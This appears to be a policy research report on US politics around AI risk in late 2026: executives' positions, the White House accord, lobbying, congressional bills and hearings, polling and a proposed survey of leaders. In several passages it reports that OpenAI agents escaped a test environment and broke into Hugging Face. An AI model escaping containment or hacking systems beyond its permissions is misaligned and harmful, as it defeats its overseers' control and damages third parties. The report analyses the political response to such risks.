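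Altman agreed with the September essay within hours and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI. The next day he welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details needed work. His own proposal was for an industry-wide standards body that would work with federal agencies and national laboratories.

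Musk replied, "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker idea than Amodei's, because it would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test, before the model's release. Musk's reply is therefore poor evidence that he supports the plan.

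Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, played down the fear of runaway AI and emphasised each company's responsibility for its own products, according to an earlier version of the Associated Press report on the White House accord (2026). Meta's chief AI scientist took a different view from Zuckerberg and had signed the July letter. A researcher who recorded only one position per company would therefore leave out one of Meta's two views.

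### The White House accord

On 29 September, while Congress was still divided over what to do, Donald Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as the signatories. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, December 2026) names Altman instead of Brockman. The September list is probably right, since it dates from the day of the signing and gives each signatory's title.

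The companies agreed to set up controls to monitor their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to stop models from hacking into systems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. The signatories did not choose a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two companies could do very different amounts of work to keep the same promise.

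None of the four commitments would make a company slow down, which helps explain how Amodei and Zuckerberg could both sign. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step, while Amodei said on the day that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. Like the later summit declarations, the accord attracted people with differing views because it left out the points in dispute.

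The accord also adds little to the score for public positions, because the companies made promises about their own conduct. On government policy, the signatories agreed only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time, which doesn't commit any of them to support a bill.

| Executive | What he recognises | What he asks of government | What he or his company has committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
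| Amodei, Anthropic | Loss of control, and misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism | Binding rules for all frontier companies, including limits on pace | Embedded evaluators, the accord |
| Altman, OpenAI | Risk of extinction (2023), need to slow down as models improve | Federal safety requirements, without details | Embedded evaluators, the accord |
| Musk, xAI | AI could destroy civilisation (2023) | No specific measure in his replies to Amodei | The accord |
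| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Risk of extinction (2023), need for a slower pace | Federal agencies to work with an industry standards body | The accord, which Pichai signed for Google |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Plays down runaway AI | No specific measure in his comments on the accord | The accord |
| Huang, Nvidia | Plays down runaway AI | No specific measure in his comments on the warnings | The accord |

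At least three of these six, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, have said that the danger is real and that government has a part in dealing with it, so the group scores 2 for recognition. Public positions score 1 because only Amodei and Hassabis have proposed anything specific enough for somebody to oppose. Serious discussion scores 2 because Altman said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks, and Anthropic has brought in evaluators on a continuing basis. This shows attention within companies but doesn't show that any official spent time on the subject. Breadth is blank because executives are only one kind of participant.

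### Whether the warnings are good for business

Huang suggested in September that AI companies were emphasising security problems because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian company Cohere, compared the proposed cooperation to a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes this argument most fully, claiming that heavy regulation would keep new competitors out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that his company is winning the race and preparing to go public.

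The worry that regulation could hurt smaller competitors is reasonable. If an audit cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $100 million. A law could avoid this by exempting smaller developers, and Amodei aims his proposals at frontier companies. A limit on the pace of development is harder to defend against this worry, because it could preserve the leader's position. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

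The critics also have financial interests. Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down, and Cohere competes with the companies that would write the standards. Anyone who dismisses a warning because the speaker has a financial stake would have to dismiss the critics' reassurances for the same reason.

There is also evidence that some of the warnings are sincere. OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for more than two weeks and then, on 28 September, halted the rollout of another model over safety concerns. Such delays cost money, although OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits after the July attack. Amodei worked on AI's risks in 2016, years before he had a company to promote. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but thezvi thinks its record is mixed, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

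Even a large expense can be hard to interpret. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. If that is right, Anthropic is spending heavily on outside scrutiny, but Accenture also stands to lose about $200 million a year if it upsets Anthropic.

The investor David Sacks objected more simply that executives who think superintelligence is too dangerous can agree not to build it, without demanding a law first. The signatories of the July letter had already given the usual answer that competitive pressure prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. This is a good reason not to expect a company to stop by itself, but a weaker excuse for putting off much less drastic measures, such as letting in evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI did not wait for their rivals before promising to do that.

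An executive who offers to slow down if everyone else does gives up little until the others accept. Legislators can still learn something from the offer, because an executive who has publicly asked for a rule will find it embarrassing to oppose that rule in a bill.

Amodei and several of his rivals probably believe their warnings, but each seems to prefer a remedy that suits his company. Their beliefs also haven't stopped them from competing to build AI. Musk, for example, incorporated xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter calling for a pause.

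An executive's motive matters less for measuring the agenda than for measuring recognition of the danger. An executive who wants a licensing law only because it would hurt a rival has still taken a public position on licensing, but he may not believe that the danger exists.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Executives can call for regulation while their companies lobby against it, so their statements need to be checked against donations and positions on specific bills. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it, although OpenAI's Altman had signed the extinction statement the year before. Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed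 the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal, which is a reasonable position, but a company can use that argument to oppose state bills for years if Congress is unlikely to act.

Total lobbying budgets are much less informative, because a company could spend the same sum supporting or opposing a safety law. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. The disclosure forms list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed, but filers don't have to report which side they took.

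Election spending is easier to interpret because political groups usually say which candidates they support. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It backs candidates who prefer light national rules to separate state laws. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among its main backers. In September 2025, Meta announced its own super PAC to support state candidates friendly to AI. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

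These donations fit Anthropic's and Meta's public positions fairly well. OpenAI's position is harder to determine, because Brockman gave his money personally and Altman has asked for federal requirements. But Brockman also signed the accord for OpenAI, and a legislator who wants to know what the company would accept should probably consider both. All these commitments came before the July attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Later filings could, if a donor stopped giving to one side or started giving to the other.

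### Surveying a few dozen people

There appears to be no published survey of AI company executives. The nearest substitute would be a February 2026 survey of leaders in AI safety, in which 59 people due to attend a small meeting on existential risk estimated the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median estimate was 25 per cent. People were invited to that meeting largely because they already worked on such dangers, whereas Huang and Zuckerberg run their companies whatever they think about extinction. Using the attendees to represent executives would therefore leave out much of the disagreement.

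A survey of executives would be hard to keep anonymous. If eight companies each had five people with real influence over training and release, there would be only 40 people to survey. Even with names removed, breaking the results down by company and job would leave many categories with one person. If five chief executives were known to have taken part and the results showed that all five opposed a licensing law, readers would know how each had answered.

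Executives' public statements make their anonymous survey answers easier to identify. Amodei has said that there is a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". If the researchers published each respondent's answers without a name, and only one person had answered 25 per cent, readers would guess that it was Amodei and could then read his other answers. They might also guess wrong and attribute another executive's answers to him.

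Repeating the survey could also reveal an individual executive's answer. Suppose ten executives put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent on average. The next year, one has left the industry and the other nine give the same answers as before, which average 15 per cent. The ten original answers add up to 200 and the remaining nine to 135, so the one who left must have answered 65 per cent. Readers couldn't be certain that the other nine hadn't changed their answers, but a journalist might print the figure anyway.

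Researchers can more honestly promise confidentiality than anonymity, since they know who gave each answer but will not reveal it. They can publish results only for groups of at least five, use broad ranges instead of exact percentages, and leave out quotations that would identify someone. They could also combine executives with senior policy and safety staff, though the results would no longer show what the people in charge think. None of these steps protects the records from a court order, which would worry executives whose companies are preparing to sell shares and face questions from regulators about what they knew.

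The executives most worried about exposure may not answer, and in such a small group their absence could greatly change the result. If 24 of 40 executives took part and 18 of them supported a licensing law, the true share of support among all 40 could be anywhere from 45 to 85 per cent. Coding executives' public statements avoids both the risk of exposure and the missing answers, since those statements are already attributed by name. Confidential interviews would be more useful for learning what the statements omit, such as whether a safety team had asked for a delay in the past three months and whether it got one.

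## AI risk in the US Congress from September to December 2026

In January 2026, only about a dozen members of Congress were on record as worried about AI risk. By mid-September, the Senate's Democratic leader was demanding a classified briefing on advanced AI, a Republican committee chair was helping to negotiate a safety bill, and a Senate subcommittee was investigating OpenAI. Yet by early December, neither chamber appears to have voted on any of the main proposals to reduce the risk.

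### From the July attack to the new majority

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Anthropic reported a similar incident. Congress reacted most strongly two months later, after a resignation.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself, and said the people building it believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of that within ten years above 10 per cent, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams.

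Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes what members of Congress did the next day. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, proposed a special session of Congress on AI. Democrat Ro Khanna called for a new federal regulator, and fellow Democrat Chris Van Hollen called for urgent talks with China. Republican senator Josh Hawley told Sam Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the July attack. One policy adviser said that most politicians were hearing from an AI researcher for the first time. Researchers had testified to Congress in 2023, but only a few members sit on the subcommittee that heard them.

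Several of the proposals predated Coxon's resignation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill on advanced models in June, and Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their shutdown bill over the summer. Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar announced a proposal to ban superintelligence the week before Coxon quit. Coxon's warning mostly drew attention to existing proposals, which fits Kingdon's theory that problems and proposals develop separately.

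The exception was a bill that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune. Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the talks, according to people close to them (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far it should go. By 29 September the negotiations had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

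When Congress returned from its summer recess on 14 September, the House had only four working days left before members went home to campaign. On 3 November Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new members take their seats in January. In the first week of December Sanders told the Senate that AI development should be considered a national emergency, but the Associated Press found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain.

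### Recognition

Sanders and Casar clearly pass the recognition test. Sanders warned that advanced AI "could escape our control with catastrophic consequences", and Casar called the researchers' warnings an emergency that Congress had to deal with. Klobuchar said her bill was about catastrophic nuclear or biological threats that AI might make possible.

Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, called the subject "scary stuff" on television in September. In November he hoped that the parties would find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. He seems to have accepted much of Coxon's message but distrusted Coxon, having shared posts questioning whether Coxon was working with non-profits that donate to liberal causes.

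The party leaders are harder to score. Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, wanted his briefing to cover tests of advanced AI, China's access to chips, and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. The tests and attacks are close to AI risk, while chip access is mostly about rivalry. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said lawmakers needed to "act urgently" on AI, which could refer to almost any of its dangers.

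Hawley is hard to classify because he recognised loss of control, but not clearly on a catastrophic scale. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that his letter to Altman used recent warnings about existential risk to support the investigation. But at a hearing on 30 September, he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The harms he described were an agent crashing a hospital emergency room or shutting down a bank.

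Congress still scores 1, as it did in January, because a score of 2 would need about 134 concerned members. The Hindustan Times reported that "dozens" were promoting proposals on AI models. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI safety caucus in November, and Obernolte's bill has 12 sponsors including him. Adding a dozen or so others who spoke out, and assuming that nobody is counted twice, gives about 50 people, or 9 per cent of Congress, though some may have joined the caucus out of general interest in AI. The number of concerned members had probably risen severalfold since January, but the scale is too coarse to show this because a score of 1 covers anything from one member to 133.

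### Serious discussion

Hawley's hearing was called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he had invited Altman, who declined to appear. Chris Painter, who runs METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told senators that agents now work too fast for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) notes that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

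Outside the hearing room, Hawley's investigators sent OpenAI 16 questions. Sanders invited colleagues to a closed briefing by Geoffrey Hinton and two other experts, one of whom had helped investigate the July attack. Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had been negotiating over details such as a "duty of care". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) explains that this duty would have let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

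This is enough for a 2, because an investigation and a negotiation both take continuing work. A 2 doesn't mean that AI risk took up much of Congress's time. Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise complained on 9 September that the Senate Commerce Committee had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months and was prioritizing a bill on college sports.

### Counting the hearings

A count of hearings could check such complaints, but the result depends on how the researcher classifies the hearings. The best-known method is that of the Policy Agendas Project. According to *Studying Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson, 2000), its coders give each hearing exactly one topic, based on its predominant subject. If two subjects are evenly balanced, they choose the topic listed first. The coders revised their categories until two people working separately chose the same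 major topic at least 95 per cent of the time and the same subtopic at least 90 per cent.

The coders also record whether each hearing considered proposed legislation or gathered facts, and they write a short summary so that other researchers can reclassify the hearing. Baumgartner and colleagues prefer this coding to keyword searches, whose results shift as vocabulary changes over the decades.

AI is not one of the project's 19 major topics for Congress. A hearing on rogue agents or chip exports might go under technology, defence or crime. A count for this report therefore needs two categories of its own, AI risk and all other AI subjects. Three hearings from September to early December can serve as an example.

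| Date | Hearing | Predominant subject | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Senate subcommittee, "Rogue AI" | Agents acting outside human control | AI risk |
| Early December | Private hearing with Jensen Huang of Nvidia | Security of chip sales to China | Other AI subject |
| 3 December | Public Senate Banking Committee hearing with Huang | Security of chip sales to China | Other AI subject |

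One hearing in three was about AI risk, and none was about a particular bill. There seems to be no complete public list of AI hearings for these months, so the true total may well be higher and the share could be quite different.

The classification of the one positive result, Hawley's hearing, is also debatable. When many hearings fell between two subjects, the project's coders gave them a separate category, such as military health care, so that users could decide which subject to count them under. A category for "AI agents and cybersecurity" would also be reasonable, and Hawley's hearing would fit it well. Moving the hearing there would reduce the count for AI risk from one to zero, even though what was said at the hearing would be the same.

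A researcher who looked only at the Commerce Committee would also have missed Hawley's hearing, which took place in a subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. Any count of hearings would leave out the time senators spent in closed meetings. In 2023 Schumer held nine private "AI Insight Forums" with executives and other guests, and the Senate never released a full record of them, according to *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026).

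### Public positions

Congress clearly scores 2 here, since Sanders, Casar and Khanna sponsored a ban on superintelligence. Luna committed to a special session. Hawley said "no, no, no" to several ideas that AI executives had supported, including an antitrust exemption, and proposed making companies liable when they design agents recklessly.

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, also took a public position when he rejected the emergency session to regulate AI that Luna, a member of his own party, had proposed in response to warnings about catastrophe. He told CNN that if Congress rushed into such a session, "we will lose the race to China". He wanted Congress to meet the leading AI executives instead.

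Donald Trump doesn't count towards Congress's score, but he can veto its bills. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But he had earlier said that he favoured kill switches, and two weeks after the 14 September statement he signed the voluntary White House accord with AI companies. He appears to oppose binding rules more than safety measures themselves, though without a law requiring kill switches, they depend on companies keeping their promises.

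Other refusals are less informative. Cruz said it "makes no sense" to move AI from existing committees to a new one. As a committee chair, he has an obvious interest in who handles AI, and his objection doesn't show whether he would vote for a safety law.

These disagreements were mostly within the parties. Luna disagreed with Johnson, and Sanders wanted a ban while many Democrats preferred safety reviews or compulsory reporting. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety and regulation, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A researcher who treated a party split as the sign of a political issue would therefore have identified data centres but missed AI risk.

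### Breadth of involvement

Members of both parties in both chambers were involved in the debate over AI risk, as were the White House and outside groups. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the administration to publish the details of its voluntary review of new models. A legal group sued OpenAI in California over the July attack. Leadership Now, an organisation of business leaders, wanted the government to have the power to stop companies from deploying catastrophically risky models. In December a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all development of the most advanced AI.

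OpenAI also emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to pass safety legislation. AI risk scores 2 on breadth. It scores 1 on recognition and 2 on every other test, so it was a political issue in Congress that autumn.

### Whether a decision was scheduled

The main bills had made little formal progress by early December. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reviews most of them. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers another, which Mark Warner introduced with two other Democrats.

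| Proposal | Published text | Hearing on the bill | Committee vote | Floor vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Introduced in both chambers in September | None known | None known | None known |
| Klobuchar's negotiations with Cruz and Thune | None known | None | None | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | Introduced before the elections | None known | None known | None known |
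| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Introduced in the summer | None known | None known | None known |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte) | Introduced in June, revision under way | None known | None known | None known |

The proposals differ widely. The Sanders-Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligence, but Common Dreams reported before the bill was introduced that it would ban developers from creating it. The difference matters because the July attack happened before any release. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to get into secured systems without permission, which OpenAI's agents had arguably already shown. Whether the bill would treat those agents as superintelligence therefore depends largely on whether a system must meet every part of the definition.

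The narrower Kill Switch Act would impose a shutdown requirement on companies and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Whether federal law should override state AI laws was one of the hardest questions. The Klobuchar draft would have let the government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In November, Democrat Lori Trahan, who had worked on the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him, which might make the bill stronger but lose Republican votes.

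Congress did reach decisions on other AI subjects. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on permits for construction and energy projects that would also protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. AI was therefore on the decision agenda that autumn because of electricity and China, but AI risk was not on it.

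All the bills in the table will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Schumer's office has promised to prepare legislation for an "ambitious AI agenda" in January, but no vote is scheduled.

### How voters ranked AI

Politicians and experts may care about AI risk more than voters do. A former congressman who was running for a House seat in Virginia made a similar argument in The New Republic. He wrote that people in technology circles talked almost entirely about existential risk, while voters asked him about scams, jobs and how to protect their children. But voters also raised existential risk, including a 73-year-old watermelon grower who told him that "rogue bots" might kill everyone. At one town hall, a third of the questions were about AI, though people who attend a candidate's town hall are not typical voters.

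Polls are better evidence. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* report two NBC News polls. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) describes a poll by Navigator Research. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC conducted another, and Common Dreams reports one by the progressive firm Data for Progress.

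| Poll | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | AI data centres: 3% |
| NBC News exit poll, November | How far data centres affected the vote for Congress | "Crucial" 23%, "major" factor 33% |
| Navigator, 3,000 midterm voters | Issues that motivated the vote | Cost of living first; AI absent from the main findings |
| AP-NORC, September | Speed of AI development | "Too fast": 64% |
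| Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters, September | Pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence | Support 68%, oppose 25% |

The 3 per cent and the 56 per cent from NBC can both be right, because voters in October had to choose one issue above all others, while the exit poll named the subject for them and let them call any number of issues crucial. The gap resembles the one between volunteered and prompted mentions in Kingdon's interviews, and the lower figure is again the better guide to priorities. CBS News also found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters (*Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026), but this may not be separate evidence, because the two networks have pooled their exit polling in the past.

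Reports of the exit poll also differ on its wording. Reason says that voters were asked about "AI data centers", while Crowell & Moring says "AI and data centers". A voter who feared rogue AI but didn't mind data centres might answer yes only to the second. Either way, the 56 per cent includes people angry about their electricity bills. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy, but the figure is weak evidence of a mandate on AI risk.

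Data centres mattered to voters, who approved restrictions in nearly all of 41 local ballot contests. However, *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, in the Free Press Journal, cites a Wisconsin poll in which data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. CBS found that people who thought AI did more harm than good tended to oppose having a data centre nearby, so voters do connect the two subjects. But it is hard to say how much of the opposition comes from fear of AI itself.

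The last two polls in the table are the most closely related to AI risk. Most respondents agreed when a pollster described a problem or a remedy, including 63 per cent of Republicans in the Data for Progress poll. These polls don't show how many people would put the issue ahead of health care. Pollsters didn't ask voters in any of the five polls to rank loss of control or catastrophic misuse against other concerns.

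At most, these polls show that voters favour action on AI risk without treating it as a priority. Nobody has asked leaders to rank it either, so it is unknown whether they differ from voters. A senator who fears a catastrophe might still rank AI risk below inflation, and most senators said little about it all autumn.

### A lasting shift or a brief alarm

Klobuchar's negotiations went from momentum to deadlock in 19 days. This fits Downs's cycle, in which alarm fades once people learn what solving the problem would require. By November, much of Congress's interest in AI had moved to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and the sale of chips to China. In September, even OpenAI's head of global affairs, who wanted legislation, had described the opportunity to pass it as open "for now".

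Schumer's forums in 2023 led to a bipartisan report that recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI, including safeguards, but several AI bills with support from both parties failed to become law. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, said in November, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

But some of the work on AI risk continued after the election, when candidates no longer needed to respond to that week's headlines. The AI safety caucus started in November with chairs from both parties, and it plans to help Congress respond quickly when AI systems malfunction. Hickenlooper withheld his support in the contest for Senate Democratic leader while he pressed both candidates for a committee on AI. Several newly elected members, including Abdul El-Sayed in the Senate and Scott Wiener in the House, have detailed plans to prevent an AI catastrophe. California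 enacted two laws that create independent checks on AI companies, and the laws will remain in force whatever Congress does.

Newsweek also points to the election results, in which 13 of the 15 House Republicans it counted as defeated had records that favoured the rapid adoption of AI. That would mean little if most House Republicans had similar records, and voters had many other reasons to reject the president's party. Reason notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Members of Congress could learn from these results to be careful about data centres, but they would learn very little about superintelligence.

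The rise in attention to AI risk seems more likely than not to last, mainly because more members and their staff now work on the subject regularly. But the 2023 effort was also bipartisan and lasted for months, so activity from September to December isn't enough to tell whether attention will last. That may depend on whether there are new incidents.

Attention to AI risk will not be enough to pass a law. Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. If Trump vetoes a bill, they will need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him. Some incoming committee chairs are also resisting a select committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. The first useful evidence will come early in 2027, when sponsors decide whether to reintroduce their bills and chairs decide whether to hold hearings on them.

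## A repeated survey of policy leaders on AI risk, worked through

By December 2026 AI risk had become a political issue in Congress, but nobody could tell whether the attention would last or how leaders ranked the danger against their other priorities. A survey that asked policy leaders the same questions twice a year could show both. No such survey seems to exist yet, but two earlier ones, one of local officials and one of federal policymakers, offer lessons.

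### What two earlier surveys measured

In the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the non-profit CivicPulse surveyed a random sample of elected officials in US counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. A year later, it asked a new sample the same questions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers of the 524 officials who completed the first survey and the 504 who completed the second.

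The share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Support grew from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The overall rise is about six standard errors (a standard error is the typical amount by which chance alone moves a result), so chance is not a plausible explanation. The evidence that the parties converged is weaker, because the difference between their increases was not statistically significant.

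In the main analysis, answers did not change significantly between the two years on any of the 17 questions about AI's likely effects, such as those on jobs and surveillance. But that analysis treated "don't know" as a neutral answer. When Hatz and colleagues instead estimated what those respondents would have answered, they found that officials had become significantly more pessimistic about at least four subjects: quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation. A survey on AI risk should therefore report "don't know" separately, since many leaders will not have made up their minds.

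Anyone who looked only at support for regulation would have overestimated AI's place on local agendas, because across the two years 57 per cent of officials thought their own local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. None of the questions dealt with catastrophic misuse or loss of control; the closest was about rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair.

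For the much larger federal survey, the consulting firm Penta Group questioned 2,060 people in early 2026. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), 27 per cent said that AI informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. This measures use of AI, and an official can use AI often without ever thinking about whether it could cause a catastrophe.

Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports a more relevant result. Respondents chose the three areas "in the greatest need of additional federal regulation" from a list, and 51 per cent included AI. Cryptocurrencies came second with 34 per cent. AI was a single item on the list, so the 51 per cent could include respondents who were thinking of deepfakes or children's chatbots.

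Axios describes the respondents as federal policymakers and senior staff. Penta's chart also lists "key opinion formers", without explaining who they were or how many took part. Penta does not report a response rate or how it found its respondents. A random sample of 2,060 would be accurate to within about two percentage points, but a large sample can still be unrepresentative. Penta found that six in ten respondents used AI daily, while another commercial survey of Washington policy insiders, reported by Agility PR (2026), found that 96 per cent did. Both figures may be accurate for the people who answered.

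### The list of offices

The new survey would start with a fixed list of 400 offices, chosen by written rules so that another team could rebuild it.

| Group | Whom to invite | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | 40 party leaders and senior members of committees that could handle a bill on AI risk, plus 40 drawn at random from everyone else | 80 |
| Congressional staff | The main policy aide to each of those 80 members, plus 40 senior committee staff | 120 |
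| Federal officials | Holders of the top posts for technology, security and emergencies in ten departments and agencies | 80 |
| State legislators | Chamber leaders and chairs of technology committees in 20 states, four from each | 80 |
| AI company executives | The five people with most influence over training, release and policy at each of eight companies | 40 |

The 40 members drawn at random are there to show whether concern has spread beyond the committees that deal with AI. They will probably be the hardest to recruit, because many will feel they have nothing to say about AI.

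The list misses influential people who hold none of these offices. To find them, each respondent would end the interview by naming up to five people outside their own office they had dealt with most on AI policy in the past year. Anyone named by at least three respondents from at least two groups would also be invited. This should bring in some lobbyists, scientists and campaigners. Such people do answer surveys. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass K Street* (2026) questioned 187 senior figures from lobbying, trade associations, non-profits and think tanks in March.

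The results for nominated people should stay separate from the main figures, because these people will know more about AI than the office-holders do and their number will vary from one wave to the next. If 20 of them joined the second wave and most were worried about AI risk, the overall share of worried respondents would rise even if no office-holder had changed her mind.

### Ten questions

| | Question | What it measures |
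|---|---|---|
| 1 | What problems have taken up most of your working time in the past three months? Name up to five. | Serious discussion, unprompted |
| 2 | Which AI issues, if any, has your office worked on in that time? | AI risk compared with other AI subjects |
| | *The interviewer now defines AI risk: catastrophic harm from advanced AI, through misuse or loss of control.* | |
| 3 | In the past three months, has your office held or attended a hearing or briefing on this risk, given anyone an assignment on it, or considered a proposal and dropped it? | Serious discussion, own office |
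| 4 | Think of the five colleagues outside your office with whom you work most. How many have spent an hour or more in meetings on this risk in that time? | Serious discussion, others |
| 5 | Have you said in public what government should or should not do about this risk? Where? | Public positions, own |
| 6 | Which other leaders in your institution have publicly supported or opposed a specific measure on it? | Public positions, others |
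| 7 | Who has contacted your office about this risk in that time: either party, another public body, a company, a campaign group, scientists, members of the public? | Breadth |
| 8 | Is your institution due to vote or otherwise decide on a measure to reduce this risk in the next six months? Which measure, and when? | Decision agenda |
| 9 | Which is closest to your view? The danger is real and government should deal with it. It is real but not government's business. It is not a real danger. I have no settled view. | Recognition, own |
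| 10 | How many of the same five colleagues would choose the first of those answers? | Recognition, others |

Executives would skip question 8, because a company's decision to delay a model does not put anything on a government's agenda. Every question would include a "don't know" option.

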